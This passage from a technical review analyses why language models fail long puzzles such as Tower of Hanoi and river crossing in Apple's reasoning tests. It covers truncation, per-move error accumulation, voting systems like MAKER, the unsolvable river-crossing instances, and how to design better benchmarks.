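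The researchers suggest that writing the solution in one go lets a model reproduce a sequence it saw in training. Choosing moves one by one breaks up that sequence and exposes the model to positions that are rare in published solutions. This explanation is plausible and fits *LEAD*'s finding that most Hanoi errors are errors in choosing moves. If it is right, scores on the full-list version overstate how well a model can choose moves.

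The evidence is weak, though. The researchers ran each test only once and acknowledge that the results may reflect chance. The interactive test used only the versions without a long chain of reasoning, so it provides little evidence about the reasoning models that the dispute is mainly about. The history in the prompt also grew with every move, which may have made later choices harder.

### One move per call, with the strategy supplied

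Stepwise versions have also succeeded, on far larger puzzles than any in Apple's test. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Writing that many moves in a single response would take about 10 million tokens. MAKER instead prompted gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a long chain of reasoning, for one move at a time.

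Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, so the previous move determines whether that disk should move next. For every step, MAKER collected at least three answers and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.

In preliminary tests of several models, adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. This suggests that a larger puzzle does not make the individual moves harder for a model that has the strategy and sees only the current position.

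A higher output limit would not have helped with single moves either. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. The extra length may have been a result of difficulty with the move rather than its cause.

Gemini failed at eight disks with short responses, while a smaller model in MAKER solved 20 disks with even shorter ones. Both experiments avoided the output limit, so the limit cannot explain the difference. MAKER also supplied the strategy and used voting to correct mistakes. Its result is good evidence that a language model can carry out the Hanoi procedure reliably with enough support, but it does little to show which part of that support Apple's models were missing.

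*LEAD* comes closer to separating these factors. It always supplies the strategy and compares three ways of solving the puzzle:

- The model writes the entire solution in one response.
- The model writes as many moves as it can, stops where it likes, and continues from that position in a new prompt.
- The model makes one move per prompt and sees only the current position.

The version with restarts removes the output limit and most of the reason to abbreviate, since a model can stop whenever the list gets too long for it. If either had been the main obstacle, restarts should have worked about as well as single moves. Single moves generally worked better across Hanoi and checker jumping, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

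The researchers conclude that separating the steps from one another matters more than keeping the text short. For o4-mini on Hanoi with up to 12 disks, they found an error rate of at most 8 percent at any single step, or no more than two wrong answers in 25 samples. Twenty-five samples per step are too few to distinguish an error rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, a difference that matters greatly over the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require.

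### Letting the model run code

Khan and colleagues object more generally to the restrictions of Apple's test. They argue that it measured an "agentic gap", the difference between what a model can work out and what it can carry out without tools, rather than a limit on reasoning. In their view, a model that has to list thousands of moves is only simulating a computer, when with tools it could write a program and run it.

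Khan and colleagues also describe the Hanoi collapse as a "resource cliff" at 13 disks and say it matches the failures Apple reported. Their arithmetic is correct, but Claude collapsed at 8 disks and R1 at 9. They add that reasoning uses about 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of the output limit on moderately hard puzzles. Even 20,000 tokens of reasoning would leave 44,000, enough for a complete 12-disk move list.

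Their experiments with code tools used river crossing, so they provide no direct evidence about Hanoi. With a code tool, the Hanoi task would be the Lua test plus one step, in which the model runs its program and returns the output. Models that can write the program would presumably succeed at any size whose output fits in the answer or a file.

Khan and colleagues propose testing models both with and without tools. This is sensible because the two tests measure different things, but a model's success with a code tool would not explain why it had failed without one.

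### Telling truncation, abbreviation and wrong moves apart

Researchers can find the cause of most failures if they keep the full responses and record a little more than the final score. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark designed to resist contamination from training data, counts the tokens before and after each answer and flags responses that come close to the token limit. Most model providers also report whether a response ended on its own or hit the limit.

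| Cause of failure | What the response looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The list breaks off at the output limit | Record the token count and the reason the response ended |
| Abbreviation | The moves are legal but stop early, or there is an algorithm and no list | Ask the model to continue from the last position |
| Moves listed without working them out | The model says the task is too long, then soon makes a wrong move | Read the reasoning, then ask for the next move from the position before the error |
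| A slip in a full attempt | The model works through the moves but gets one wrong | Ask for that move again several times, with only the position and the strategy |

One response can belong to more than one row. *BeyondBench* gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tries to solve a seven-disk puzzle. Its first 22 moves are correct, but move 23 is illegal. The model lists more invalid moves and stops at move 63 of 127, stating that all the disks have reached the target peg. A six-disk solution takes 63 moves, so the model may have mixed up the two sizes. The output limit did not cause the answer to be too short, and the attempt had already failed 40 moves earlier.

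Before running the test, a researcher can calculate how many tokens a complete list of moves takes, double that if the prompt also asks for the list in the reasoning, and leave out puzzle sizes that would exceed the output limit. For the remaining sizes, the same model should solve the same puzzles both in one response and in short steps, with the same strategy in the prompt and the same number of trials. None of the experiments with Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek described above met all of these conditions.

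A better simulator could also record the first move that fails to bring the goal closer, even if that move is legal. A short program can calculate the fewest moves left to the goal from any legal arrangement of disks. This would locate the first mistake and show whether a model that never breaks a rule is making progress.

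## How single errors add up over long solutions

A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi only about 8 percent of the time. A score near zero could therefore come from a model that uses a correct method but makes occasional mistakes. Whether that describes the models Apple tested depends on how their error rates changed as the puzzles grew.

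### What a steady error rate predicts

If the error rate per move stays the same, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of a flawless solution. A model that solves 80 percent of its attempts at seven disks should solve about 64 percent at eight, 41 percent at nine and 17 percent at ten.

DeepSeek R1's results fit this pattern. The model solved 18.2 percent of its attempts at eight disks, so under this pattern it should solve about 3 percent at nine. At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail about 43 percent of the time, so R1's "collapse" at nine disks could be part of a smooth decline.

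Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results do not fit a constant error rate per move. Even if Claude solved only 50 percent of seven-disk puzzles, a constant rate would imply 25 percent at eight disks, where it almost never succeeded. Its first illegal move also came earlier than its results on smaller puzzles would suggest. Shojaee and colleagues place that move at around move 40 in eight-disk attempts, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.7 percent per move. A model with that rate would solve five-disk puzzles only 58 percent of the time, but Claude almost always solved them.

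To move eight disks to the third peg, a player first moves the top six there, so the first 63 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the same as the six-disk solution. Models that usually solved six disks were therefore going wrong during a sequence they could produce in the smaller puzzle. Something about the larger puzzle made the same moves less reliable. The models may have switched to a different method when they saw more disks, or the extra reasoning before the answer may have interfered with it. Apple's scores don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against a single error rate for all puzzle sizes.

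### Turning off random sampling

Critics of Apple's paper pointed to random sampling as a source of error. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it will sometimes draw a wrong token even when the right one is much more probable. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token.

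Shojaee and colleagues used R1 to test whether sampling causes the collapse, since they could run it on their own servers with exact control of the temperature. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, and this test used zero, which removes sampling. In Tower of Hanoi, R1 failed at eight disks without sampling. With sampling, it had scored 18.2 percent at eight and failed at nine. The difference was larger in Blocks World, where R1 failed at four blocks without sampling. With sampling, it scored 44.1 percent at four and did not reach zero until 30. The researchers conclude that sampling does not cause the collapse and can even delay it.

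This rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument, that R1's most probable token was always right and it made mistakes only when sampling picked a less probable one. If that were true, R1 would have solved every puzzle at temperature zero.

The test does not rule out that errors accumulate in general, because sampling is only the last step in producing a token. The model must first work out which disk is on top of which peg and whose turn it is to move, and those calculations can go wrong without any randomness. Randomness could help with such errors. If R1 gives 55 percent probability to a wrong peg and 45 percent to the right one at a difficult move, it picks the wrong peg every time at temperature zero, but with sampling it picks the right one in 45 percent of attempts.

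The comparison between eight and nine disks also uses very little data. Apple's researchers used one puzzle per size, and a model run without sampling gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. R1's zero at eight disks is therefore close to a single failed attempt, however many times they repeated it. A model that succeeds 18 percent of the time would usually fail a single attempt.

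Apple's researchers have a better argument in the shorter puzzles. Models failed at checker jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. A model that got one move in ten wrong would still finish that puzzle about 8 percent of the time, so small random slips are a poor explanation for those failures.

### Attention errors that build up to a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers*, by Suvrat Raju (International Centre for Theoretical Sciences, Bengaluru) and Praneeth Netrapalli (Google DeepMind), gives a more detailed account for long, repetitive tasks with one correct output, such as adding large numbers. Each step depends on only a few earlier tokens, and the model should ignore the rest.

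A Transformer uses attention to set how much each earlier token influences the next one. Raju and Netrapalli assume that a trained model sets these weights slightly wrong, so that every irrelevant token has a little influence. In a short text this does no harm, because the model outputs whichever token in its fixed vocabulary is closest to its computed result. A small distortion leaves the right token closest, so the error disappears, much as rounding 6.98 gives 7. In a longer text, more irrelevant tokens contribute, and at some point the distortion becomes large enough that a wrong token is closest.

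To turn this into a formula, they consider the largest distortion that occurs anywhere in an answer of length c. They assume that it has q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whose typical size grows in proportion to c. The answer is correct if the combined distortion stays below a threshold. The resulting accuracy is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, an integral that extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, the same integral stopped at a finite point. The ratio is the probability that the sum of the squares of q values drawn from a bell curve stays below a limit that shrinks as c grows.

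The parameter r measures the model's noise per unit of length. The parameter q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, which should be small if only a few wrong tokens compete with the right one. Both parameters depend on the model and the prompt. At a length of 1/√r, the average squared distortion equals the squared threshold, and accuracy is around 60 percent for most values of q.

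When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Threshold model | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With a constant error rate, accuracy starts falling immediately as solutions get longer. In the threshold model, it stays close to 100 percent at first and then drops quickly, which looks much more like a collapse. Even then, the tested model's method doesn't change or break down at any particular length.

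### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning turned on, on eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of multiplications and additions
- choosing the list items with the largest sum when no two may be neighbours
- the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed procedure
- binary addition
- multiplication by a fixed four-digit number

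The study used about 200,000 prompts in all, typically 200 for each model at each length. The formula fitted nearly every combination of model and task well, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

The researchers report that a formula assuming independent errors at a constant rate fitted badly, but they do not publish a comparison of its curve with theirs. They explain the poor fit by arguing that errors within one answer are related. If a model misrepresents a token early on, that token keeps distorting the rest of the answer. It is unsurprising that their formula fits somewhat better, since it has two adjustable parameters and the constant-rate formula has one.

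For Hanoi, they gave the models ten disks with shuffled labels and the binary rule for choosing each move, then varied the number of moves requested. Accuracy fell as it had in Apple's test, and the formula described the fall. With the fitted parameters, accuracy would be about 60 percent at 34 moves for R1, 62 moves for Flash and 115 moves for Pro. Pro's curve gives 99 percent accuracy at 58 moves and 14 percent at 231.

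Raju and Netrapalli argue that the fall came from an accumulation of small errors rather than a collapse of reasoning, because the prompt already contained the rule. The experiment shows that a steep fall can occur even when a model has no strategy left to find, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in Apple's test. Extended to the 255 moves of an eight-disk puzzle, R1's fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 0.2 percent, but R1 scored 18 percent on Apple's version. The shuffled labels must have made the task much harder, perhaps because a model can no longer tell from the numbers which of two disks is smaller. The formula also does not explain why models fail on the first 63 moves of one puzzle when they can write the same moves in another.

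The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their assumption that one set of slightly wrong weights describes the model at every length. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and makes the model split the numbers into lists of digits, pair up the digits and carry in a fixed order. Pro's accuracy then fit the formula. However, the fitted value of q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

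A good fit also does not confirm that attention is the cause. In a variant of the formula, the distortions from different tokens are unrelated, so the typical distortion grows only with the square root of length. This variant fits equally well on average, but the researchers prefer their own formula because its values of q are easier to interpret. They also chose the bell curve for simplicity.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an attempt to reduce the errors. If models fail because they attend to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. The researchers had Flash multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that the digit in the hundreds place was labelled x². According to the fitted parameters, Flash's accuracy then fell to about 60 percent at 16 digits instead of 7. The stronger Pro model, with an ordinary prompt, fell to that level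 at 11 digits. The polynomial prompt also told Flash to check its conversions carefully, which may account for some of the gain.

### Running a given plan for as long as possible

Sinha and colleagues measured execution with a task that involves even less planning than Hanoi. A model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of its words, which are common five-letter words. It is then given words from the dictionary and must keep a running total of their numbers. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, and the sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to look up numbers and add.

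In one experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and answered without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

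Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's previous answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. The models made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it.

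A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a text full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Asking models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help. Removing old turns from the text did help, but this works only when the task doesn't need information from those turns.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. This result may not carry over to Apple's test, where models wrote the whole solution in one response, because a model that ignores mistakes in earlier turns may still be affected by a mistake earlier in its own chain of reasoning.

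Self-conditioning also cannot explain every drop in whole-puzzle accuracy, because when one mistake fails the entire attempt, later mistakes make no difference. In Hanoi, the effect matters only if the earlier mistake did not already end the attempt. Examples are a legal move in the wrong direction, or a wrong position in the reasoning that the model then builds on. The effect matters more in practical tasks, where an agent can recover. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts at three sets of more realistic tasks for AI agents and estimated that 20 to 48 percent of those attempts involved something similar.

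Finally, they gave models many words at once and searched for the most words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. The table shows the results for four reasoning models, with the error rate per step that each result would imply if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
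|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A running total is easier than Hanoi in one respect, because numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle add several at once. When the researchers repeated the test with small matrices to multiply, where the order matters, written reasoning again made a large difference.

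Sinha and colleagues attribute Apple's Hanoi results to failures of execution, arguing that the models must have had the plan because they followed it for many moves. That is plausible for Hanoi, but in general a model can produce many correct opening moves from memory, so a good start doesn't prove that it has a plan for the rest.

### Voting on a million moves

If errors on single moves are rare and unrelated, a system can remove them by voting on each move. MAKER, which Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks this way, accepting a move only once it led by three votes.

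If the first three answers agree, the move is settled. If one of the first four differs, the score is 3 to 1, and the leading answer needs one more vote to win 4 to 1. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. With a required lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

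| Accuracy of one answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Without voting, even the model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would have essentially no chance, because it would make about a thousand mistakes along the way.

For a single long response, halving the error rate allows one more disk. With voting, if each answer is right 99.9 percent of the time, requiring a lead of one more vote makes errors about a thousand times rarer, which is enough for about ten more disks. The number of calls still doubles with each disk, and 20 disks took more than three million calls.

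The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model's most common answer is wrong at even one step, more votes only make that mistake more certain, for the same reason that setting the temperature to zero did not prevent R1 from failing. In preliminary tests with 10,000 randomly chosen steps, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no step where it was wrong both times. But the full run included one very hard step, number 10,241, which took 18 votes. One peg held disk 13 alone, and another held eleven disks with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Several answers treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The list of disks for that peg begins with 14, so the model had probably read it from the wrong end.

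Such shared mistakes are also why MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. When the researchers instead repaired the formatting and kept those answers, they found more steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting does not always help this much. Sinha and colleagues got only small gains from majority voting with Gemma3 on the running totals. Gemma3's prompt contained the whole conversation, including its earlier mistakes, while each MAKER prompt contained only the previous move and the current position. Under both the threshold model and self-conditioning, a short, clean prompt like MAKER's should prevent errors from building up.

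### What the supplied strategy leaves untested

MAKER's prompt supplied the strategy, in which the smallest disk always moves clockwise. The surrounding program divided the puzzle into single moves, passed each position to the next call and stopped after the right number of steps.

The rule in MAKER's prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, MAKER could follow it correctly for all 2,097,151 moves and still finish with the whole stack on the wrong peg. A solver has to notice that an odd number of disks requires moving the smallest disk in the opposite direction, and no single call in MAKER tests whether a model would notice this.

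Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from what they call insight, and say that their experiment isolates execution. For Hanoi, the missing insight is small, because models suggest this strategy when asked. It would be much larger for a puzzle with no known rule, or a project that nobody has yet divided into steps. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had models split multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on how to split them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models can also break a task into steps, though multiplication is another task with a well-known method.

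### Newer models, with and without tools

Apple's thresholds of eight and nine disks are for models from early 2025. GPT-5, released later that year, could already complete 2,176 steps of the running-totals task. If Hanoi moves were equally easy for it, that would be enough for 11 disks, which take 2,047 moves. Hanoi moves may well be harder, so this is only a rough indication of how quickly a threshold can go out of date. Disks are also a poor unit of progress. GPT-5's limit was 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the same increase in Hanoi moves would add only about four disks.

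In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond some size their accuracy fell abruptly, often by more than 50 percent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Such drops therefore still occurred in newer models.

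Utsho and colleagues' interpretation is less convincing. They expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and they take an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. But their own discussion of Hanoi includes the formula for a steady error rate and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. They also define the collapse threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point, including the curve for a model with a steady error rate.

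*BeyondBench* compares GPT-5 models with and without tools on 44 kinds of generated problems, including Hanoi. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17 percent for GPT-5, 16 percent for GPT-5-mini and 44 percent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three. This fits the view that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out steps, which a program does reliably. The accuracy figures cover all the tasks, so the effect on Hanoi could be larger or smaller.

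*BeyondBench* is also not designed to find the largest Hanoi puzzle a model can solve. It limits the puzzle to eight disks for models that can write 32,000 tokens, to leave ample room for reasoning. A model that solved every such puzzle might still fail at nine disks or fifteen.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show how many disks those models can handle without tools. The number of disks matters little when a model can use a code tool.

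## River crossing and the unsolvable instances

Some river-crossing puzzles have no solution, unlike Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved with any number of disks. If there are too many pairs for the boat, no sequence of crossings gets everyone over safely. The first version of Apple's paper included unsolvable puzzles of this kind and marked models wrong for failing them.

### When the puzzle has a solution

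Apple's puzzle about actors and agents is a modern version of the jealous husbands puzzle, in which three couples cross a river in a boat that holds two people. According to *River Crossing Problems* (2018), the jealous husbands puzzle first appeared in a collection by the medieval scholar Alcuin, and the version with missionaries and cannibals followed about a thousand years later. Other variants have four or five couples and a boat that holds three.

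According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, the puzzle with N pairs and a boat that holds k people has a solution for any N if k is 4 or more. For smaller boats, it has one only if N ≤ 2k − 1, so a boat for two can get at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five. (The formula also allows one pair with a boat for one, which is impossible because whoever crosses has to bring the boat back.) *LLM+AL* (2025), which uses variations on missionaries and cannibals from a 1998 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, gives the same limit for that puzzle. With a boat for three, five missionaries and five cannibals can cross, but six of each cannot.

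The limit follows from the safety rule. When agents are on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Actors can be apart from their agents only while all the agents are on one bank.

All the agents start on the left bank and finish on the right. Unless the boat can hold all of them at once, there must be a stage with agents on both banks. A boat for two or three has room for only one complete pair. During this stage, one pair can cross, but then a pair has to bring the boat back, so the number of people on each bank ends up the same. Only the crossings that begin and end this stage can make progress.

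With a boat for three, the first of these crossings can take at most three agents, who join their actors on the right bank. One pair then returns with the boat. The last crossing of the stage must take every agent still on the left, again at most three. The largest possible number of agents is therefore 3 − 1 + 3 = 5, or 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 with a boat for two. A boat for four avoids the limit because two complete pairs can cross and one can return, so each round trip adds one pair to the right bank.

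The table shows the fewest crossings for each combination, with an asterisk for the ones in Apple's test.

| Pairs | Boat for two | Boat for three | Boat for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5* | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 11* | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | no solution | 9* | 5 |
| 5 | no solution | 11* | 7 |
| 6 | no solution | no solution* | 9 |
| 100 | no solution | no solution | 197 |

### Puzzles that nobody can solve

Apple's researchers used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups. In the first version of the paper, this included puzzles with six or more pairs, which can't be solved with a three-person boat, so no model could have scored above zero on them.

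In their comment, Opus and Lawsen pointed out the unsolvable instances and called them the most concerning of the problems they had found. They wrote that models received zero scores "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The scores were meaningless, but the comment gives no example of a model recognizing that a puzzle had no solution. A model that invented an illegal list of crossings would also have scored zero.

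The prompt made it hard for a model to answer that the puzzle was unsolvable. Its question, "How should they cross the river?", implied that a crossing was possible, and the instructions required a complete list of moves. If a model had explained that the puzzle was impossible and given no list, Apple's format filter would probably have excluded this correct response.

These puzzles also can't show how models respond to increasing difficulty. A model might write less on a six-pair puzzle because it stops searching early or because it has determined that there is no solution. It might also write more because it keeps searching for one.

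### Apple's reply

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding still holds because models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

Three pairs can cross in a two-person boat, and removing the larger puzzles does not change the scores at three pairs. The unsolvable puzzles therefore cannot explain why the collapse began at three pairs, which answers the main objection.

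The reply gives weaker support to the claim that performance collapses as puzzles get larger. Only four solvable sizes remain, and the prompt contains a full solution for the smallest, which has two pairs. A model could solve that puzzle by copying the example and then fail at three pairs because it had never been able to solve such puzzles. That would be a real weakness, but it would not show that a method that works on small puzzles fails on larger ones.

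In one published response, a model failed even with two pairs. In the prompt's example, the second pair crosses, the second agent brings the boat back, and the two agents then cross together. The model considered the same first two moves but rejected them, claiming that the first actor was now with the second agent and without their own agent, who was in fact still on the same bank.

The model then made the opposite mistake. In its final answer, the second pair crosses to join the first actor while the first agent is on the other bank. This breaks the safety rule, but the response describes the solution as perfect. In both errors, the model misapplied the rule to a group of four people, which has nothing to do with the length of the solution. One response does not show how common such errors were.

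The results at three pairs also suggest trouble with individual crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions stayed valid only until about move 4. If a model gets one crossing in five wrong, its first error will come at move 5 on average, and it will complete 11 crossings only about 9 percent of the time. A one-in-five error rate is far higher than the rate behind Claude's Hanoi failures.

Apple's remaining results are therefore good evidence that the tested models were bad at this puzzle as presented. They are much weaker evidence of a general limit on reasoning, especially since Lawrence Chan's rerun suggested that models did better when the prompt used one of the puzzle's older names.

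### A hundred pairs and a boat for four

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river-crossing test using only puzzles that have solutions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four passengers. They ran each combination ten times.

Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with boats for two. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on these, especially with five pairs.

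The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy because a simple routine solves it:

1. Two complete pairs cross.
2. One of those pairs brings the boat back.
3. The pair that returned crosses again with a new pair, and the routine repeats until everyone is across.

No actor is ever away from their own agent, so the safety rule can't be broken. Each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank. After N − 2 round trips, two pairs remain on the starting bank, and they cross together. The total is 2(N − 2) + 1 = 2N − 3 crossings, which is the minimum possible. For 100 pairs, that is 197 crossings.

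To write out all 197 crossings correctly in at least half of its attempts, a model must get fewer than about 1 in 280 crossings wrong, if errors are independent and equally likely throughout. Gemini met that standard but consistently failed at Hanoi from about eight disks, which take 255 moves. A model following the crossing routine only has to remember which pair is next, while in Hanoi it has to choose each move from a changing arrangement of disks. Solving 100 pairs therefore shows that a model can reliably follow a short routine, but doesn't show that it can search for a solution.

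### Why five pairs are harder

With five pairs and a boat for three, the routine fails because the boat can't hold two complete pairs. The solver has to send actors ahead of their agents and reunite them at the right moment. Only 94 of the 1,024 ways to divide the ten people between the banks are safe.

The hardest step in a shortest solution is the fifth crossing. Three actors are waiting on the far bank, and the boat is on the starting bank with five agents and two actors. Those seven people can board the boat in 63 ways. Four are legal, and only sending over the three agents whose actors have already crossed makes progress.

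The next two crossings are similarly restricted. One of the three pairs has to come back, although this looks like a step in the wrong direction. The three agents now on the starting bank then cross together, leaving their actors behind. A solver that always keeps pairs together or never sends an agent back will not find this solution.

The boat's capacity matters because it determines which safe positions a solver can move between. The small share of safe positions does not by itself explain the difficulty. That share is far smaller with 100 pairs, but the routine passes only through safe positions, so a solver using it never has to look for them.

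Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest instead that with a boat for three, groups of more than five pairs have longer solutions but also more of them, so one is easier to find. This contradicts their own condition, under which those groups have no solution. They are right that five pairs lie on a boundary, but that boundary separates solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones. Random satisfiability formulas are also hardest near a boundary of this kind.

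Puzzles on that boundary are not always hard for a model. With a boat for two, at most three pairs can get across, and their shortest solution has the same 11 crossings and the same kind of restricted step in the middle. Yet Gemini did well on the puzzles with a boat for two, which presumably included this one. One reason may be that the solver has only 10 possible boatloads to consider at the restricted step, instead of 63. Another may be that this is the classic version of the puzzle, with many published solutions.

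With only ten trials per combination, small differences in success rates could easily be due to chance. A model that succeeds half the time will get between two and eight successes in about 98 percent of ten-trial tests. The contrast between 5 pairs and 100 is more convincing because Gemini's token use also supports it.

The experiment does not fully support the abstract's claim that Apple's river-crossing failures "turn out to hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations". The models Apple tested had also failed at three pairs, where a solution exists, and the new test used a different model, Gemini. Gemini's success shows that a reasoning model from 2025 could solve puzzles of this kind, which counts against a limit shared by all such models, but it does not explain why Claude failed.

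### Checking the puzzles before the test

A solver could have identified the unsolvable puzzles before testing any model on them. If breadth-first search runs out of positions without reaching the goal, the puzzle has no solution. For six pairs, there are 190 safe ways to divide the people between the banks, or at most 380 positions counting which bank the boat is on. A computer can search these almost instantly.

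The search stays small for much larger groups because the pairs are interchangeable, so which pair has crossed doesn't affect whether the puzzle can be solved. *River Crossing Problems* uses this symmetry to analyse the puzzle. N pairs can be safely divided between the banks in only 3N + 1 essentially different ways, or 301 for 100 pairs. A researcher without a solver can still confirm that a puzzle is solvable if any model produces a valid solution, but can't conclude that it is unsolvable because every model fails.

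Unsolvable puzzles can be useful if the prompt allows "impossible" as an answer and the scoring program accepts it. McCarthy's list of variations on missionaries and cannibals includes an impossible one. Five pairs and six pairs with a boat for three would make a good test. Only the five-pair puzzle is solvable, so a model that always gave a solution or always answered "impossible" would get one of the two wrong, as with the matched satisfiability formulas.

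Apple's test would have had another problem even if every puzzle had been solvable. The boat grew from two places to three when the fourth pair was added, so two settings changed at once. The shortest solutions for two, three, four and five pairs take 5, 11, 9 and 11 crossings, so the four-pair puzzle has a shorter solution than the three-pair one. If a model did better at four pairs than at three, the larger boat could be the reason.

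It would have been better to use a boat for three at every size from two to five pairs. Only the number of pairs would then change, and the solutions would take 3, 5, 9 and 11 crossings. This still gives only four sizes. A boat for four works for any number of pairs, but the same simple routine solves them all. River crossing is therefore poorly suited to testing across many sizes.

The newer benchmark by Utsho and colleagues also varies the number of pairs and the boat's capacity together, so a failure at a higher level could come from either change or both. The performance of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview remained stable as the level rose, while the other four models often failed from the second level onward. This is further evidence that some newer models handle the puzzle well.

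Researchers can also use a solver to measure difficulty directly. The length of the shortest solution is one measure, but it would rank 100 pairs with a boat for four as far harder than five pairs with a boat for three. The number of legal boatloads that make progress at the most restricted step is more informative here. The number of different shortest solutions is another possible measure, and *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (2022) shows how to count them with algebra, without listing them all.

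Scoring should also match the task in the prompt. Opus and Lawsen note that Apple's Blocks World prompt asks for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepts any valid one. A specialized program can easily find a nearly shortest solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. A model that followed the instructions might therefore have attempted a much harder problem than the one Apple scored.

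None of these measures accounts for how familiar a puzzle is. A researcher could estimate the effect of familiarity by giving a model the same river-crossing puzzle twice, once with jealous husbands and once with invented roles. Both versions would have the same difficulty by the solver's measure, so a consistent gap between the model's scores would have to come from the wording.
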